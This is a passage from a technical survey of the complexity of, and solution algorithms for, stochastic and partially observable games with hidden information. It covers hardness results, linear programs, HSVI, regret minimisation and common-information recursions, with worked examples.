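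PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. One such problem involves a huge network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A route that starts at a known dead end must finish at another, and the task is to find a second dead end. Following the route may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that always takes polynomial time.

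Many hardness proofs start from Pure-Circuit, the problem of assigning 0, 1 or "undecided" to each wire in a looped network of logic gates so that every gate's rule holds. One kind of gate has two outputs, at least one of which must be 0 or 1 whatever the input, so leaving every wire undecided is not a solution. The proofs turn the circuit into a game in which each wire is a player's probability of choosing some action, with payoffs set so that these probabilities satisfy the gates' rules in equilibrium.

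In a game with hidden types, each type can be treated as a separate player. Two players with 50 types each become 100 players, each facing a weighted mixture of the 50 on the other side. Two actions per type are then enough to encode a circuit. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 0.191-equilibrium of such two-action games. They also study an older circuit problem whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1. It is PPAD-complete if each gate may be wrong by a constant below 1/6, and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards, so proofs that start from it cannot establish hardness for larger errors.

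### One player who cannot see the state

With several stages, a single player who sees the state can find the best plan in polynomial time. If the player sees only signals of the state, deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected payoff is PSPACE-complete when there are fewer stages than states. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

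The computation needs little memory because the best continuation after one signal does not depend on what the player would have done after another, so a computer can evaluate the branches one at a time and reuse the same memory. With two actions, two signals and 40 stages there are about $10^{24}$ branches, but the computer only has to keep track of its place on the current one.

### Two players who see different things

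The problem becomes much harder when two players receive different signals, even if they share the same payoff. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether such players have a joint plan that reaches a given payoff is NEXP-complete, again for games with fewer stages than states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, whereas they only believe this of PPAD and PSPACE.

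The earlier conference version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, online since 2013 under the same title, has the shortest proof. It starts from a tiling puzzle that is NEXP-complete. Given some types of square tile and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, the puzzle is to decide whether one can tile a board of $n$ by $n$ squares with a prescribed tile in the top left corner. The number $n$ is written in binary, so an $n$ of eleven digits gives a board with more than a million squares.

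The proof turns the puzzle into a game. Chance picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows each player only one of them. For a board of 1,024 by 1,024, this takes 40 stages. Each player then names a tile for their own square. Both lose 1 if

- the squares are the same but the tiles differ;
- player 1's square is the top left corner and the tile is not the prescribed one;
- the squares are neighbours, with player 1's on the left or on top, and the tiles break the rules.

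Otherwise they lose nothing. The game's states must not record the two squares themselves, because that would take about a trillion states. They record only whether the squares are equal or adjacent, which can be checked digit by digit. For example, adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its end into 0s and the last 0 before them into a 1, and a few states are enough to recognise this pattern.

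The players' expected loss is zero only if they both follow the same correct tiling of the whole board. Suppose player 1 sees column 3, row 5. Player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 sees the same square, the one to its right or the one below. Player 1's tile must therefore fit player 2's answers for all three squares. Those answers must also fit player 1's answers for other squares, and so on across the board. If both players saw both squares, they could choose a fitting pair of tiles for each case separately. Because their signals are private, they have to choose the entire plan at once, and even with three tile types, the number of possible plans has about 500,000 digits.

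The 2002 paper extends the result to games in which the two players' signals together always reveal the state, though the players cannot pool them. At the end of these games, the players must repeat their squares digit by digit. The game stores one digit from each square, and a player who gets that digit wrong is penalized. Neither player knows which digit is stored.

These results concern the best joint plan, which is always an equilibrium but may not be the only one. In the tiling game, suppose both players follow the same tiling, which contains a single forbidden pair. A player who changes a tile alone can at best repair that pair, but the two players then give different answers for the changed square. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the flawed tiling is also an equilibrium. The NEXP-hardness of finding the best plan therefore doesn't show that finding *some* equilibrium is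 equally hard.

### Competing teams and the size of the tree

In *Competition adds complexity* (2007), Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied games between two teams of two or more players. They proved that deciding whether one team has a plan that guarantees all its members a positive payoff, whatever the other team does, is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle. NP contains questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and an oracle answers such questions in a single step. In their reduction, the first team must tile a board so that the other team cannot continue the tiling from the last row. Without an opposing team, finding a good plan becomes NP-complete if each member may react only to their latest signal, the same as for one player with that restriction.

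A team behaves like a single player who forgets, because one member acts without knowing what the other has seen. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found that memory makes the same difference in two-player zero-sum games described by their full tree, which lists every possible course of play. If both players have perfect recall, an algorithm finds optimal strategies in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If a player may forget, deciding whether that player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. Miltersen and Sørensen showed that with perfect recall one can also find a sequential equilibrium in polynomial time, so the problem remains tractable when empty threats are excluded.

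The drawback is the size of the tree. In the buyer-supplier game, each month can go eight ways, because the supplier works or coasts, the buyer inspects or doesn't, and the batch is sound or faulty. With two types, a 12-month game has $2\times8^{12}$, or about 137 billion, possible endings. A 24-month game has about $9\times10^{21}$, although its rules take no more space to write down. A running time that is polynomial in the size of the tree is therefore exponential in the number of stages. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) makes the same distinction. The description of a tree includes every history, but a stochastic game can have more histories than its description has room for.

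In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the size of the game tree limits how long it takes to find an equilibrium. If there are fewer stages than states, the tree is at most exponentially large, so the game can be solved in at most exponential time. In a general-sum game, finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as in a one-stage general-sum game, even if the tree is small.

### Games without a last stage

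When play never ends, some problems become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, studied a single player whose actions change a hidden state. The uniform value always exists for one player, but according to Chatterjee and colleagues, this 2003 result implies that no algorithm can approximate it, even if the player receives no signals.

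No algorithm can approximate the value of every game with a blind player. A blind player's plan is a sequence of actions, which can be read as a text. A game can pay the player only if that text correctly records the complete run of a given computer program and the program stops. An algorithm that approximated the value would then reveal whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

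The hidden state has to check the text although it has too few values to store it. It can do so by tossing coins. Suppose two blocks of symbols, of lengths $m$ and $n$, ought to be equally long. In one test, the game picks a block at random and tosses two coins for each of its symbols. In the other, it tosses one coin for each symbol of both blocks. The chances of getting nothing but heads differ by

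$$\frac{4^{-m}+4^{-n}}{2}-2^{-(m+n)}=\frac{(2^{-m}-2^{-n})^2}{2},$$

which is zero only if $m=n$. Each test needs only enough memory to record whether a tail has come up. If the player has to write the text many times, a few more hidden states can keep score and catch a false text with high probability. The player sees nothing, so they cannot tell which test is running and adapt to it.

Two-player games with signals include the case of one blind player, so no general algorithm exists for them either. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm works because, in the games they study, the influence of the initial belief fades over time. The difficulty also disappears in zero-sum games with one informed player and a type that never changes, where the uniform value is $\operatorname{cav}u$.

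With discounting, cutting the game off at a late enough stage still gives an approximation of any desired accuracy, but exact questions can remain undecidable. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that Madani and others proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether a player with partial or no observation has a plan that reaches a given target payoff. The result holds for all the main ways of adding up payoffs.

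### Do simpler strategies help?

A natural shortcut is to look for a stationary equilibrium, which is short to write down and always exists in finite discounted games with a visible state. But the shortcut fails even when nothing is hidden and the players take turns. Hansen and Nie mention a small game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each player controls one state. The following game is of that kind, with $\lambda=1/4$:

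| State | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (player 1 moves) | Hold | 1 | 0 | A |
| A (player 1 moves) | Pass | 0 | 3 | B |
| B (player 2 moves) | Hold | 3 | 1 | B |
| B (player 2 moves) | Pass | 0 | 0 | A |

If player 2 always holds, player 1 wants to pass to earn 3 at every later stage. If player 1 always passes, player 2 wants to pass too, to collect the 3 in state A repeatedly. But then player 1 earns nothing by passing and prefers to hold, and once player 1 holds, player 2 does as well. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 passes with probability 2/3 and player 2 passes with probability 5/12.

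Each player's probabilities are chosen to make the other player indifferent, so neither strategy can be calculated alone. With many states, these dependencies can form a circuit. Hansen and Nie proved that finding a stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-taking game of this kind is PPAD-complete. The problem remains hard if the players tolerate any fixed error below about 0.0006, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Some three-player games have only stationary equilibria with irrational probabilities. With four players, finding a stationary equilibrium exactly is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

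Another way to make computation easier is to weaken the equilibrium concept. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions to all the players, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Linear programming finds one quickly in a one-stage game, but in 2023 Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that finding a stationary one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard. They used games in which only one player moves in each state. The mediator then has no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

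*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is still PPAD-complete without this feature, when both players affect the payoffs in every state but only one affects how the state changes. One version of the theorem, in which the equilibrium conditions hold on average over starting states, relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture if the error is a fixed constant. The conjecture is that satisfying most gates of a circuit is already PPAD-hard. OpenAI announced a proof in 2026, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos knew of no independent check that October, so this version remains conditional.

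The difficulty comes from requiring players to behave the same way every time a state recurs. If the recommendations may also depend on the stage number, one can work backwards from a distant last stage and solve a small linear program at each step. This takes polynomial time when everyone sees the state, but the method does not carry over to hidden types, because the uninformed player's beliefs then depend on the strategies.

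Even in one-stage games, correlation makes an equilibrium easier to compute only if the players have few enough actions to list. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player picks a point from a high-dimensional set, such as the possible divisions of a budget. Suppose player 1 wants to be close to player 2's point, and player 2 wants to be close to $f(x)$, where $x$ is player 1's point and $f$ is a given function. In a Nash equilibrium both players choose a fixed point of $f$, which is PPAD-hard to find. A mediator could instead spread its recommendations over several points, such as the corners of a triangle if $f$ rotates the set by a third of a full turn.

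To rule this out, the proof replaces $f$ by a slower function that moves each point only a small fraction of the way to $f(x)$. A short cycle of these steps must stay within a tiny region, where all the steps are nearly equal. Because the steps of a cycle add up to zero, each must be close to zero, so the points lie near a fixed point of $f$. More complicated patterns of recommendations require several speeds at once. Computing a correlated equilibrium is therefore as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium if the mediator may use only polynomially many combinations of points and the error must be small enough. For the sets of plans that come from game trees, however, polynomial-time methods exist for any fixed error.

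### An open problem with one hidden type

These results settle very little about the complexity of simple games with a hidden type. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, describes a one-stage game in which a defender protects a fixed number of targets. An attacker, whose type the defender does not know, then attacks one target without seeing which are protected. The game's description lists every attacker type with its payoffs for each target. Conitzer asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

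A defender has one guard for two buildings, A and B. The defender loses 2 from an attack on A if it is unguarded, 1 from an attack on B if it is unguarded, and nothing from an attack on a guarded building. The attacker is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Type 1 gains 3 from A and 1 from B, type 2 gains 1 from A and 3 from B, and neither gains anything from a guarded building. In equilibrium, the defender guards A with probability 3/4, type 1 attacks A with probability 2/3, and type 2 always attacks B. Type 1 is then indifferent between the buildings, and the defender prevents an expected loss of 2/3 by guarding either one.

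If we know which targets each type is willing to attack, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations and inequalities. The hard part is finding this pattern of targets. With 10 targets and 20 types, there are about $10^{60}$ possible patterns, because each type may be willing to attack any of 1,023 sets of targets.

Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they could not prove that it always runs in polynomial time. *Catcher-Evader Games*, by Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, extends the approach to a wider family of games and finds that it performs well. If the attacker has no hidden type, a similar algorithm is provably polynomial, even when the attacker can strike several targets. In ordinary two-player games, it is easy to compute the best random strategy for a player who announces it in advance and hard to compute a Nash equilibrium. That order is reversed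 in these security games, where the best announced strategy is NP-hard to compute.

Conitzer first posed the problem for a research programme in 2015. The 2026 version adds a result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra that, except in special cases, the equilibria of these games are interchangeable, so it does not matter if the two players have different equilibria in mind. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a polynomial-time algorithm or a proof that none exists.

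## Which algorithms solve the zero-sum case?

Zero-sum games with one informed player are the most tractable games with a hidden type. In a general game, the uninformed player's belief depends on a strategy they cannot see, which prevents backward induction. A zero-sum game has a value, so the informed player loses nothing by announcing their strategy in advance, as long as the type and the results of any random draws stay secret. An algorithm can therefore compute beliefs as if the uninformed player knew the strategy and updated correctly. The informed player still gets at least the guaranteed payoff if the opponent's actual belief is mistaken.

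The belief can then serve as the state, provided that the informed player knows what the other has observed.

### The belief recursion

Suppose the type is fixed and the uninformed player sees the rows. Let $p$ be the belief, $x^k(i)$ the probability that type $k$ plays row $i$, $\bar x(i)=\sum_k p^k x^k(i)$ the overall probability of that row, and $p_i$ the belief after it. The average value over $n$ stages satisfies

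$$v_n(p)=\frac1n\max_x\Big[\min_j\sum_k p^k\,G^k(x^k,j)+(n-1)\sum_i\bar x(i)\,v_{n-1}(p_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the current stage's payoff when the uninformed player picks the best column for the current belief. The second is the value of the remaining stages, averaged over the beliefs that the rows lead to. Every $v_n$ is concave in $p$, because the informed player can always split the belief with an opening lottery.

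In game A from the fixed-type section, the informed player earns 1 from Top against Left if the type is red, and 1 from Bottom against Right if it is blue. With one stage left, the informed player plays Top if the type is red and Bottom if it is blue, so $v_1(p)=\min\{p,1-p\}$, which is 1/2 at the prior of 1/2.

With two stages, suppose that red plays Top and blue plays Bottom with the same probability $a$. (The game treats the two colours alike, so nothing is lost by this.) The first stage earns $a/2$ against either column. Top moves the belief to $a$ and Bottom moves it to $1-a$, so if $a\ge1/2$ the last stage is worth $1-a$. The total is

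$$\frac a2+(1-a)=1-\frac a2,$$

which is largest at $a=1/2$. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.05 more today and costs 0.1 tomorrow, so partial revelation doesn't pay. If $a<1/2$, the total is $3a/2$, which is also lower. The informed player therefore tosses a coin at the first stage and uses the type at the second, which earns $1/4+1/2=3/4$, or 3/8 per stage.

With three stages, the total is 1 for every $a$ between 1/2 and 2/3, so revealing a little information early does not change the total, and the average value is 1/3. As $n$ grows, the averages approach the uniform value of 1/4.

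The recursion gives a strategy only for the informed player. In the two-stage game, the belief is still 1/2 after the first row is played, so the uninformed player is indifferent between the columns at the last stage. But if the uninformed player again chose each column with probability 1/2, a red type could play Top twice and earn 1/2 per stage instead of 3/8. To prevent this, the uninformed player has to play Right with probability 3/4 after Top, and Left with probability 3/4 after Bottom.

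These numbers come from a different kind of state, a list of what each type may still earn. Each type starts with a total allowance of 3/4. If the first row is Top, a red type has earned 1/2 in expectation and has 1/4 left, while a blue type still has 3/4. Playing Right with probability 3/4 holds both types to exactly these amounts. The game with these allowances as its state is called the dual game, which Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, credit to De Meyer in 1996.

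### Linear programs

The most general exact method is the sequence form, which covers every finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, including games with unobserved actions and private information on both sides. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to 1996 papers by Koller and others and by von Stengel.

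The method describes a strategy by weights instead of probabilities. The weight of a sequence of a player's own actions, given what the player saw along the way, is the product of the probabilities of choosing each action. If the player chooses Top with probability 1/2 and then Top again with probability 1/2, the weight of that sequence is 1/4. At each decision, the weights of the sequences extended by each possible next action must add up to the weight of the sequence so far, which is a linear condition. The probability of any ending is the product of the two players' weights and the probabilities of the chance events leading to it, so the expected payoff is linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed.

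When player 1's weights are fixed, finding player 2's best reply is a linear program that minimises player 1's payoff. Its dual, a companion program with the same value, is a maximisation, so it can be merged with player 1's own maximisation into a single linear program. Solving this program gives player 1's strategy, and solving its dual gives player 2's. Dividing each weight by the one before it gives the action probabilities.

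In a four-stage version of game A, the informed player has about a billion complete plans, counting both types, but only 340 weights. The number of weights still grows exponentially with the number of stages.

With one informed player and a fixed type, the program can be much smaller. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives linear programs for both players' optimal strategies in finite repeated games, and for approximately optimal ones in discounted games. The belief recursion multiplies the belief by the informed player's action probabilities, and both are unknown after the first stage. Replacing each product with a single unknown makes the problem linear.

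Let $h$ be a sequence of past rows, and $z^k_h(i)$ the probability that the type is $k$, the past rows are $h$ and the next row is $i$. Let $\ell_h$ be the payoff secured at that stage, multiplied by the probability of $h$. The informed player's problem is then to

$$\text{maximise }\ \frac1n\sum_h\ell_h\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_h\le\sum_{k,i}G^k(i,j)\,z^k_h(i)\ \text{ for every column } j,$$

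where, for each type, the $z^k_h(i)$ add up to the probability of that type and the rows $h$. In the two-stage game A, the solution has $\ell_h=1/4$ at the start, after Top and after Bottom, which again adds up to 3/4.

The columns do not appear in $h$, since they change neither the belief nor the payoff tables. The informed player therefore doesn't need to see them. For ten stages of game A, this program has 5,115 unknowns, compared with about 1.7 million if the histories included the columns. Discounted games still soon become too large. With a discount rate of 0.1 and an error of 1%, which again means 44 stages, the program for game A would have about 90 trillion unknowns.

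If the players' actions change a visible state, the history must include that state, and the informed player must see it. Shamma and co-authors published linear programs for such stochastic games in 2014 and 2015. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change of variables in a game of deception. An attacker moves on a 4-by-4 grid with two sites, and only the defender knows which site is the real target. At each step the defender openly adds a unit of resources to one site. The defender earns 1 for each unit placed at the real target before the attacker reaches a site, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real target within the ten-step horizon.

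The attacker starts out believing that site 0 is the target with probability 0.2. The defender's expected payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the target were public. The defender puts the first unit on site 1 with probability 0.29 when site 0 is the target, and on site 0 with probability 0.16 when site 1 is the target. A first unit at site 0 therefore raises the attacker's belief in that site only to 0.53. On one path, the attacker then reaches a fork between the two sites, where both directions are worth about −9.6 to the defender at this belief.

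Against the equilibrium attacker, the defender gets −16.68 whether it plays its deceptive equilibrium strategy or always reinforces the real target. But if the attacker knew that the defender always reinforced the real target, it would go straight to the site of the first unit and bring the defender's payoff back to −20.6.

Some games have enough structure to be solved without the program. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), an attacker's destination is one of two goals, and the defender doesn't know which. The attacker can move on a graph for as long as it likes, so the game tree is infinite. After each move, the defender commits resources equal to the move's length to one of the goals. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal.

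In their equilibrium, the defender chooses the likelier goal with probability equal to the fraction of the attacker's last move that brought it closer to that goal than ever before. An attacker heading for the likelier goal then has an expected cost equal to its initial distance from that goal, on any route that avoids the other goal. This type can therefore follow the other type's route to hide it without raising its own expected cost, while the other type takes the route that minimizes its expected cost against the defender's rule. With a prior of 0.6 and 0.4 on a 10-by-10 grid, the likelier type stays on the other type's route past the first turning point with probability 2/3. Since $0.6\times\frac23=0.4$, the defender then believes the two types are equally likely, and either allocation is a best reply.

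The attacker does not need to see the defender's actions, because its routes do not depend on them. Rostobaya and colleagues tested the strategy on 20-by-20 grids, with 200 random maps for each obstacle density. It did better against the equilibrium defender than two standard deceptive strategies, heading for the decoy and staying equally close to both goals. The construction relies on there being two goals and on the defender being unable to affect the attacker's position.

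### Value iteration with two bounds

A linear program over histories treats two histories separately even if they lead to the same belief, while value iteration stores values by belief. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at every belief, and performs updates only at beliefs relevant to the starting belief. HSVI was originally a method for a single decision-maker who cannot see the state. Horák, Bošanský, Kovařík and Kiekintveld adapted it to one-sided partially observable stochastic games.

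*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) defines these games so that the uninformed player sees only their own actions and signals, while the informed player sees the state, both players' actions and the uninformed player's signals. Therefore, only the informed player's actions can be hidden. The supplier in the first section could not use this method, because it does not know in which months the buyer inspected.

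Suppose the informed player maximises. Each complete strategy of the uninformed player has a worst-case cost in every state. Averaged over a belief, these costs form a plane, and the lowest of the stored planes is an upper bound on the value. The lower bound consists of points, each a belief with a payoff that the informed player can secure there. Since the value is concave, the straight lines between the points also lie below it. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

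1. At the current belief, solve the one-stage game for each player with the bound that is optimistic for that player as the value of the future.
2. Among the beliefs that can follow, move to the one with the largest gap between the bounds, weighted by its probability.
3. Stop going deeper when the gap is small enough. The tolerance can grow with depth, because discounting shrinks the effect of later errors.
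4. On the way back, solve the one-stage game again at each belief visited, and add a new plane and a new point.

The search ends when the gap at the initial belief is below the chosen error.

Game A with $\lambda=1/2$ illustrates the effect of one update. The uninformed player loses $p$ by always playing Left and $1-p$ by always playing Right, so these two planes give an upper bound of 1/2 at a belief of 1/2. The informed player can ignore the type and secure 1/4 at a belief of 1/2 and 3/16 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, which gives the lower bound.

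An update at belief 1/2 finds a better strategy for the uninformed player. They play each column with probability 1/2 at the first stage and then pick one column to play from then on, choosing Right with probability 3/4 after Top and Left with probability 3/4 after Bottom. This strategy concedes 3/8 whatever the type, so the new plane is flat and improves the upper bound at every belief between 3/8 and 5/8. The lower bound rises to 9/32, which the informed player secures by playing the row that matches the type with probability 3/4 at the first stage and ignoring the type afterwards. The update cuts the gap between the bounds at 1/2 from 0.25 to about 0.09.

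Bovy and colleagues apply the method to a player who has several possible models of the world, such as those of experts who disagree. The player must choose one plan that does as well as possible under the worst model. The opponent, nature, picks the model at the start and does nothing afterwards, so the game has a hidden type and no prior. After each HSVI search, their algorithm uses a linear program to find the worst prior for the bounds found so far, and starts the next search from that prior.

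In one set of tests, a robot moves on a square grid with several rocks, and the models differ in which rock is good. With two models and the rocks nearby, the algorithm solved a 7-by-7 grid with 99 states in 21 minutes. With the rocks far away, a 4-by-4 grid took 26 minutes, and a 5-by-5 grid still had a gap of 1.46 on a value of about 11 after an hour. On a 3-by-3 grid, finding the robust plan took twice as long as solving the models one by one with two models, 18 times as long with three and 65 times with four. A wildlife management problem with only five states and three models was still unsolved after an hour.

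### Regret minimisation and continuous actions

Counterfactual regret minimisation (Zinkevich and others, 2007) approximates an equilibrium by going through the whole game tree repeatedly, without using beliefs or linear programs. Both players start with uniformly random strategies. After each private history, the algorithm adds up over the rounds how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. This total is the action's regret. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so regrets of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The average of each player's strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, with an error that in the worst case shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds. The method allows unseen actions and secrets on both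 sides, and programs built on it have beaten top professionals at poker. It is impractical when the tree is too large to go through.

It also needs more computation as the number of actions grows, which is a problem if players choose a direction or a force from a continuum. Ghimire and colleagues (2025) study such games in continuous time, where both players see all positions and actions. When the time steps are short and the game without a secret has an equilibrium in pure strategies, an informed player with $I$ types needs to randomise over at most $I$ actions at any moment, one for each belief in the split. The uninformed player, who solves the dual game, needs at most $I+1$. Their algorithm works backwards through time and fits a neural network to the values found at sampled positions and beliefs.

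They test their method on a game in which one player heads for a secret target and tries to keep the other away from it. In a one-stage version with 16 to 144 actions per player, regret minimisation and two related methods needed more computation as the number of actions grew, while the computation their method needed did not change. In a four-stage version, their method's strategies were much closer to the known solution than those of a neural-network form of regret minimisation.

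In that solution, the informed player moves the same way whatever the target until a critical time, then heads straight for it. Optimal play in the two-stage game A follows the same pattern. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) recovers the critical time with a faster method for linear motion and quadratic costs. One part of the method chooses how the belief should split at each step, and the other solves the remaining control problem by a standard formula. With two possible targets, eight numbers to describe the positions and speeds, and ten time steps, it takes less than a minute, compared with five minutes for the group's earlier solver. Re-solving the rest of the game at each step takes about 0.07 seconds on average, fast enough to correct for random disturbances. The method does not yet cover the uninformed player.

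### Secrets on both sides

If both players have private information, neither knows what the other believes, so a single belief can no longer serve as the state. Delage and colleagues replace it with the occupancy state, the probability distribution that the strategies so far have produced over pairs of private histories. Neither player can observe this distribution, but an algorithm that plans for both can compute it. Delage and colleagues prove that the value of the remaining game depends only on the occupancy state and satisfies a recursion like Shapley's.

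Solving the stages one after another can produce a strategy that the opponent can exploit, as a version of matching pennies shows. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, then player 2 picks, and player 1 wins if the two match. If player 1 has randomised evenly, every choice by player 2 is optimal at the second stage, including always picking heads. But if player 2 always picks heads, player 1 can win every time by picking heads too. The algorithm avoids this problem by storing complete strategies for the rest of the game and randomising among them, with weights from a linear program.

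The value is concave in the probabilities of player 1's private histories if what each history implies about player 2's history is held fixed. Each stored strategy of player 2 then gives a plane, as before. To extend the bound to other occupancy states, the algorithm adds a penalty proportional to their distance from those the plane covers. It reaches any desired error in finite time, but the penalty makes the bounds loose.

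Delage and colleagues gave each method one hour to reach a 1% error on five small games. The sequence-form program was faster wherever it finished. It solved four stages of the competitive tiger game in 14 minutes, while HSVI still had a gap of 4.8% after an hour. With five stages of a game about recycling robots, only HSVI returned an answer, with a gap of about 11%.

The same group later improved on this. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) converts the original game into one with a visible state and the same value and equilibria, so value iteration methods for ordinary stochastic games apply. Each update still requires one large linear program that ties the two players' choices together. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits this program into smaller ones by letting the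 planner choose player 1's rule before player 2's, although the players still act simultaneously in the game. Once player 1's rule is fixed, the planner can find player 2's best reply separately for each private history and store the results for reuse.

The table gives their results for ten-stage games, and the longest version of each game that a common variant of regret minimisation could solve before running out of memory. The error is how far the strategy's guaranteed payoff falls below the game's value.

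| Game | Regret minimisation | 2025 method, ten stages | 2026 method, ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 5 stages in 181 s | 7,648 s, error 0.05 | 287 s, error 0.02 |
| Broadcast channel | 5 stages in 51 s | out of time | 1,377 s, error 0.05 |
| Recycling robots | 4 stages in 80 s | 23,798 s, error 0.05 | 1,616 s, error 0.00 |
| Competitive tiger | 3 stages in 17 s | out of time | 847 s, error 0.03 |

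The newer method is not always faster. On the three-stage recycling game it took 27 seconds, while the 2025 method took 5 and regret minimisation took 6. Accuracy also drops as games get longer, and the error was 0.18 on the 14-stage version of adversarial tiger. The four games have only two to four states, with at most four actions and three signals per player, but a player in competitive tiger can still have about 5 billion different private histories by the tenth stage.

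## When can play be based on what both players know?

The algorithms for zero-sum games depend on the game having a value, which a general-sum game need not have. In a general-sum game, the players can still use what they have all observed. If these shared observations lead them all to the same belief, that belief can replace the visible state in backward induction. This method works well when the belief does not depend on the players' strategies, but otherwise it can fail even though the game has an equilibrium.

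### One coordinator for each player

Nayyar and colleagues split what each player knows into common information, which every player has, and private information, which is the rest. They then imagine that each player has a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the best action may depend on what the player privately knows, the coordinator doesn't pick an action but a rule, such as "work hard if reliable, coast if unreliable", and the player applies it.

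Every strategy of the original game corresponds to a strategy of the coordinator, with the same payoffs, so the two games have the same equilibria. In the coordinators' game, however, everybody knows the same things. Let $\pi$ be the belief that the common information supports about the current state $k$ and the private information $h^1$ and $h^2$ of the two players. Suppose that after new common information $z$ the belief changes to $F_t(\pi,z)$, whatever rules the coordinators have used. Then, for a game with $T$ stages,

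$$V^1_t(\pi)=\max_{\gamma^1}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[g^1\big(k,\gamma^1(h^1),\gamma^2(h^2)\big)+V^1_{t+1}\big(F_t(\pi,z)\big)\Big],\qquad V^1_{T+1}=0,$$

where $\gamma^1$ and $\gamma^2$ are the two rules. Player 2 has the same equation with payoff $g^2$, and each rule must be a best reply to the other. For each belief this is a one-stage game with hidden types, in which a player's private information acts as the type. Finite one-stage games always have an equilibrium if players may randomise, so every step has a solution and the whole game has an equilibrium of this kind.

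In an example from the paper, the state is 0 or 1. Player 1 sees it, and player 2 gets a signal that is right two times in three. After each stage, both players learn the state, the signal and both actions. The probability that the next state is 1 depends only on the current state and on whether the two actions matched, and it is always 3/4, 1/2 or 3/5. At the last stage of the two-stage version, both players pick 1 whatever they have seen, and player 1's expected cost equals the probability that the state is 1. Adding these expected costs to the first-stage costs leaves a one-stage game, in which each player picks the opposite of what they see.

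With ten stages, the players would have to solve only 28 one-stage games, one for the first stage and three for each later stage. There are about 69 billion possible common histories at the tenth stage. In other games, the number of possible beliefs may also grow exponentially with the number of stages.

### When the belief does not depend on strategies

The essential assumption is that $F_t$ does not depend on $\gamma$. This holds if the players share everything one stage late but can fail with a longer delay. With a two-stage delay, the last action is still private, so the belief about it and the resulting state depends on the strategy of the player who took it.

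Longer delays are harmless if the players share only observations of a state that no action can influence. The assumption also holds if private information becomes outdated immediately, for example if each firm's set-up cost is drawn afresh every year.

Nayyar and colleagues explain what goes wrong without the assumption. Suppose coordinator 2 secretly changes its rule. Coordinator 1 keeps updating $\pi$ with the old rule, so $\pi$ is no longer correct, and only coordinator 2 knows this. Coordinator 2's best plan may then depend on both the correct belief and the mistaken one that coordinator 1 still uses. A best reply to a strategy based on $\pi$ may therefore depend on more than $\pi$, which undermines the recursion.

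This problem does not arise in teams, where the players have the same payoff. Nobody gains by departing from the best joint plan, so one can choose both players' rules together at every belief and update the belief with those rules. This recursion finds the best joint plan even if beliefs depend on strategies.

### Linear games with normal noise

A belief over many states and private histories is awkward to store. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which the state and the signals are linear functions with normally distributed noise, and the costs are quadratic. The belief is then always a normal distribution, and its covariance does not depend on what the players observe, so they can compute it in advance and track only the mean.

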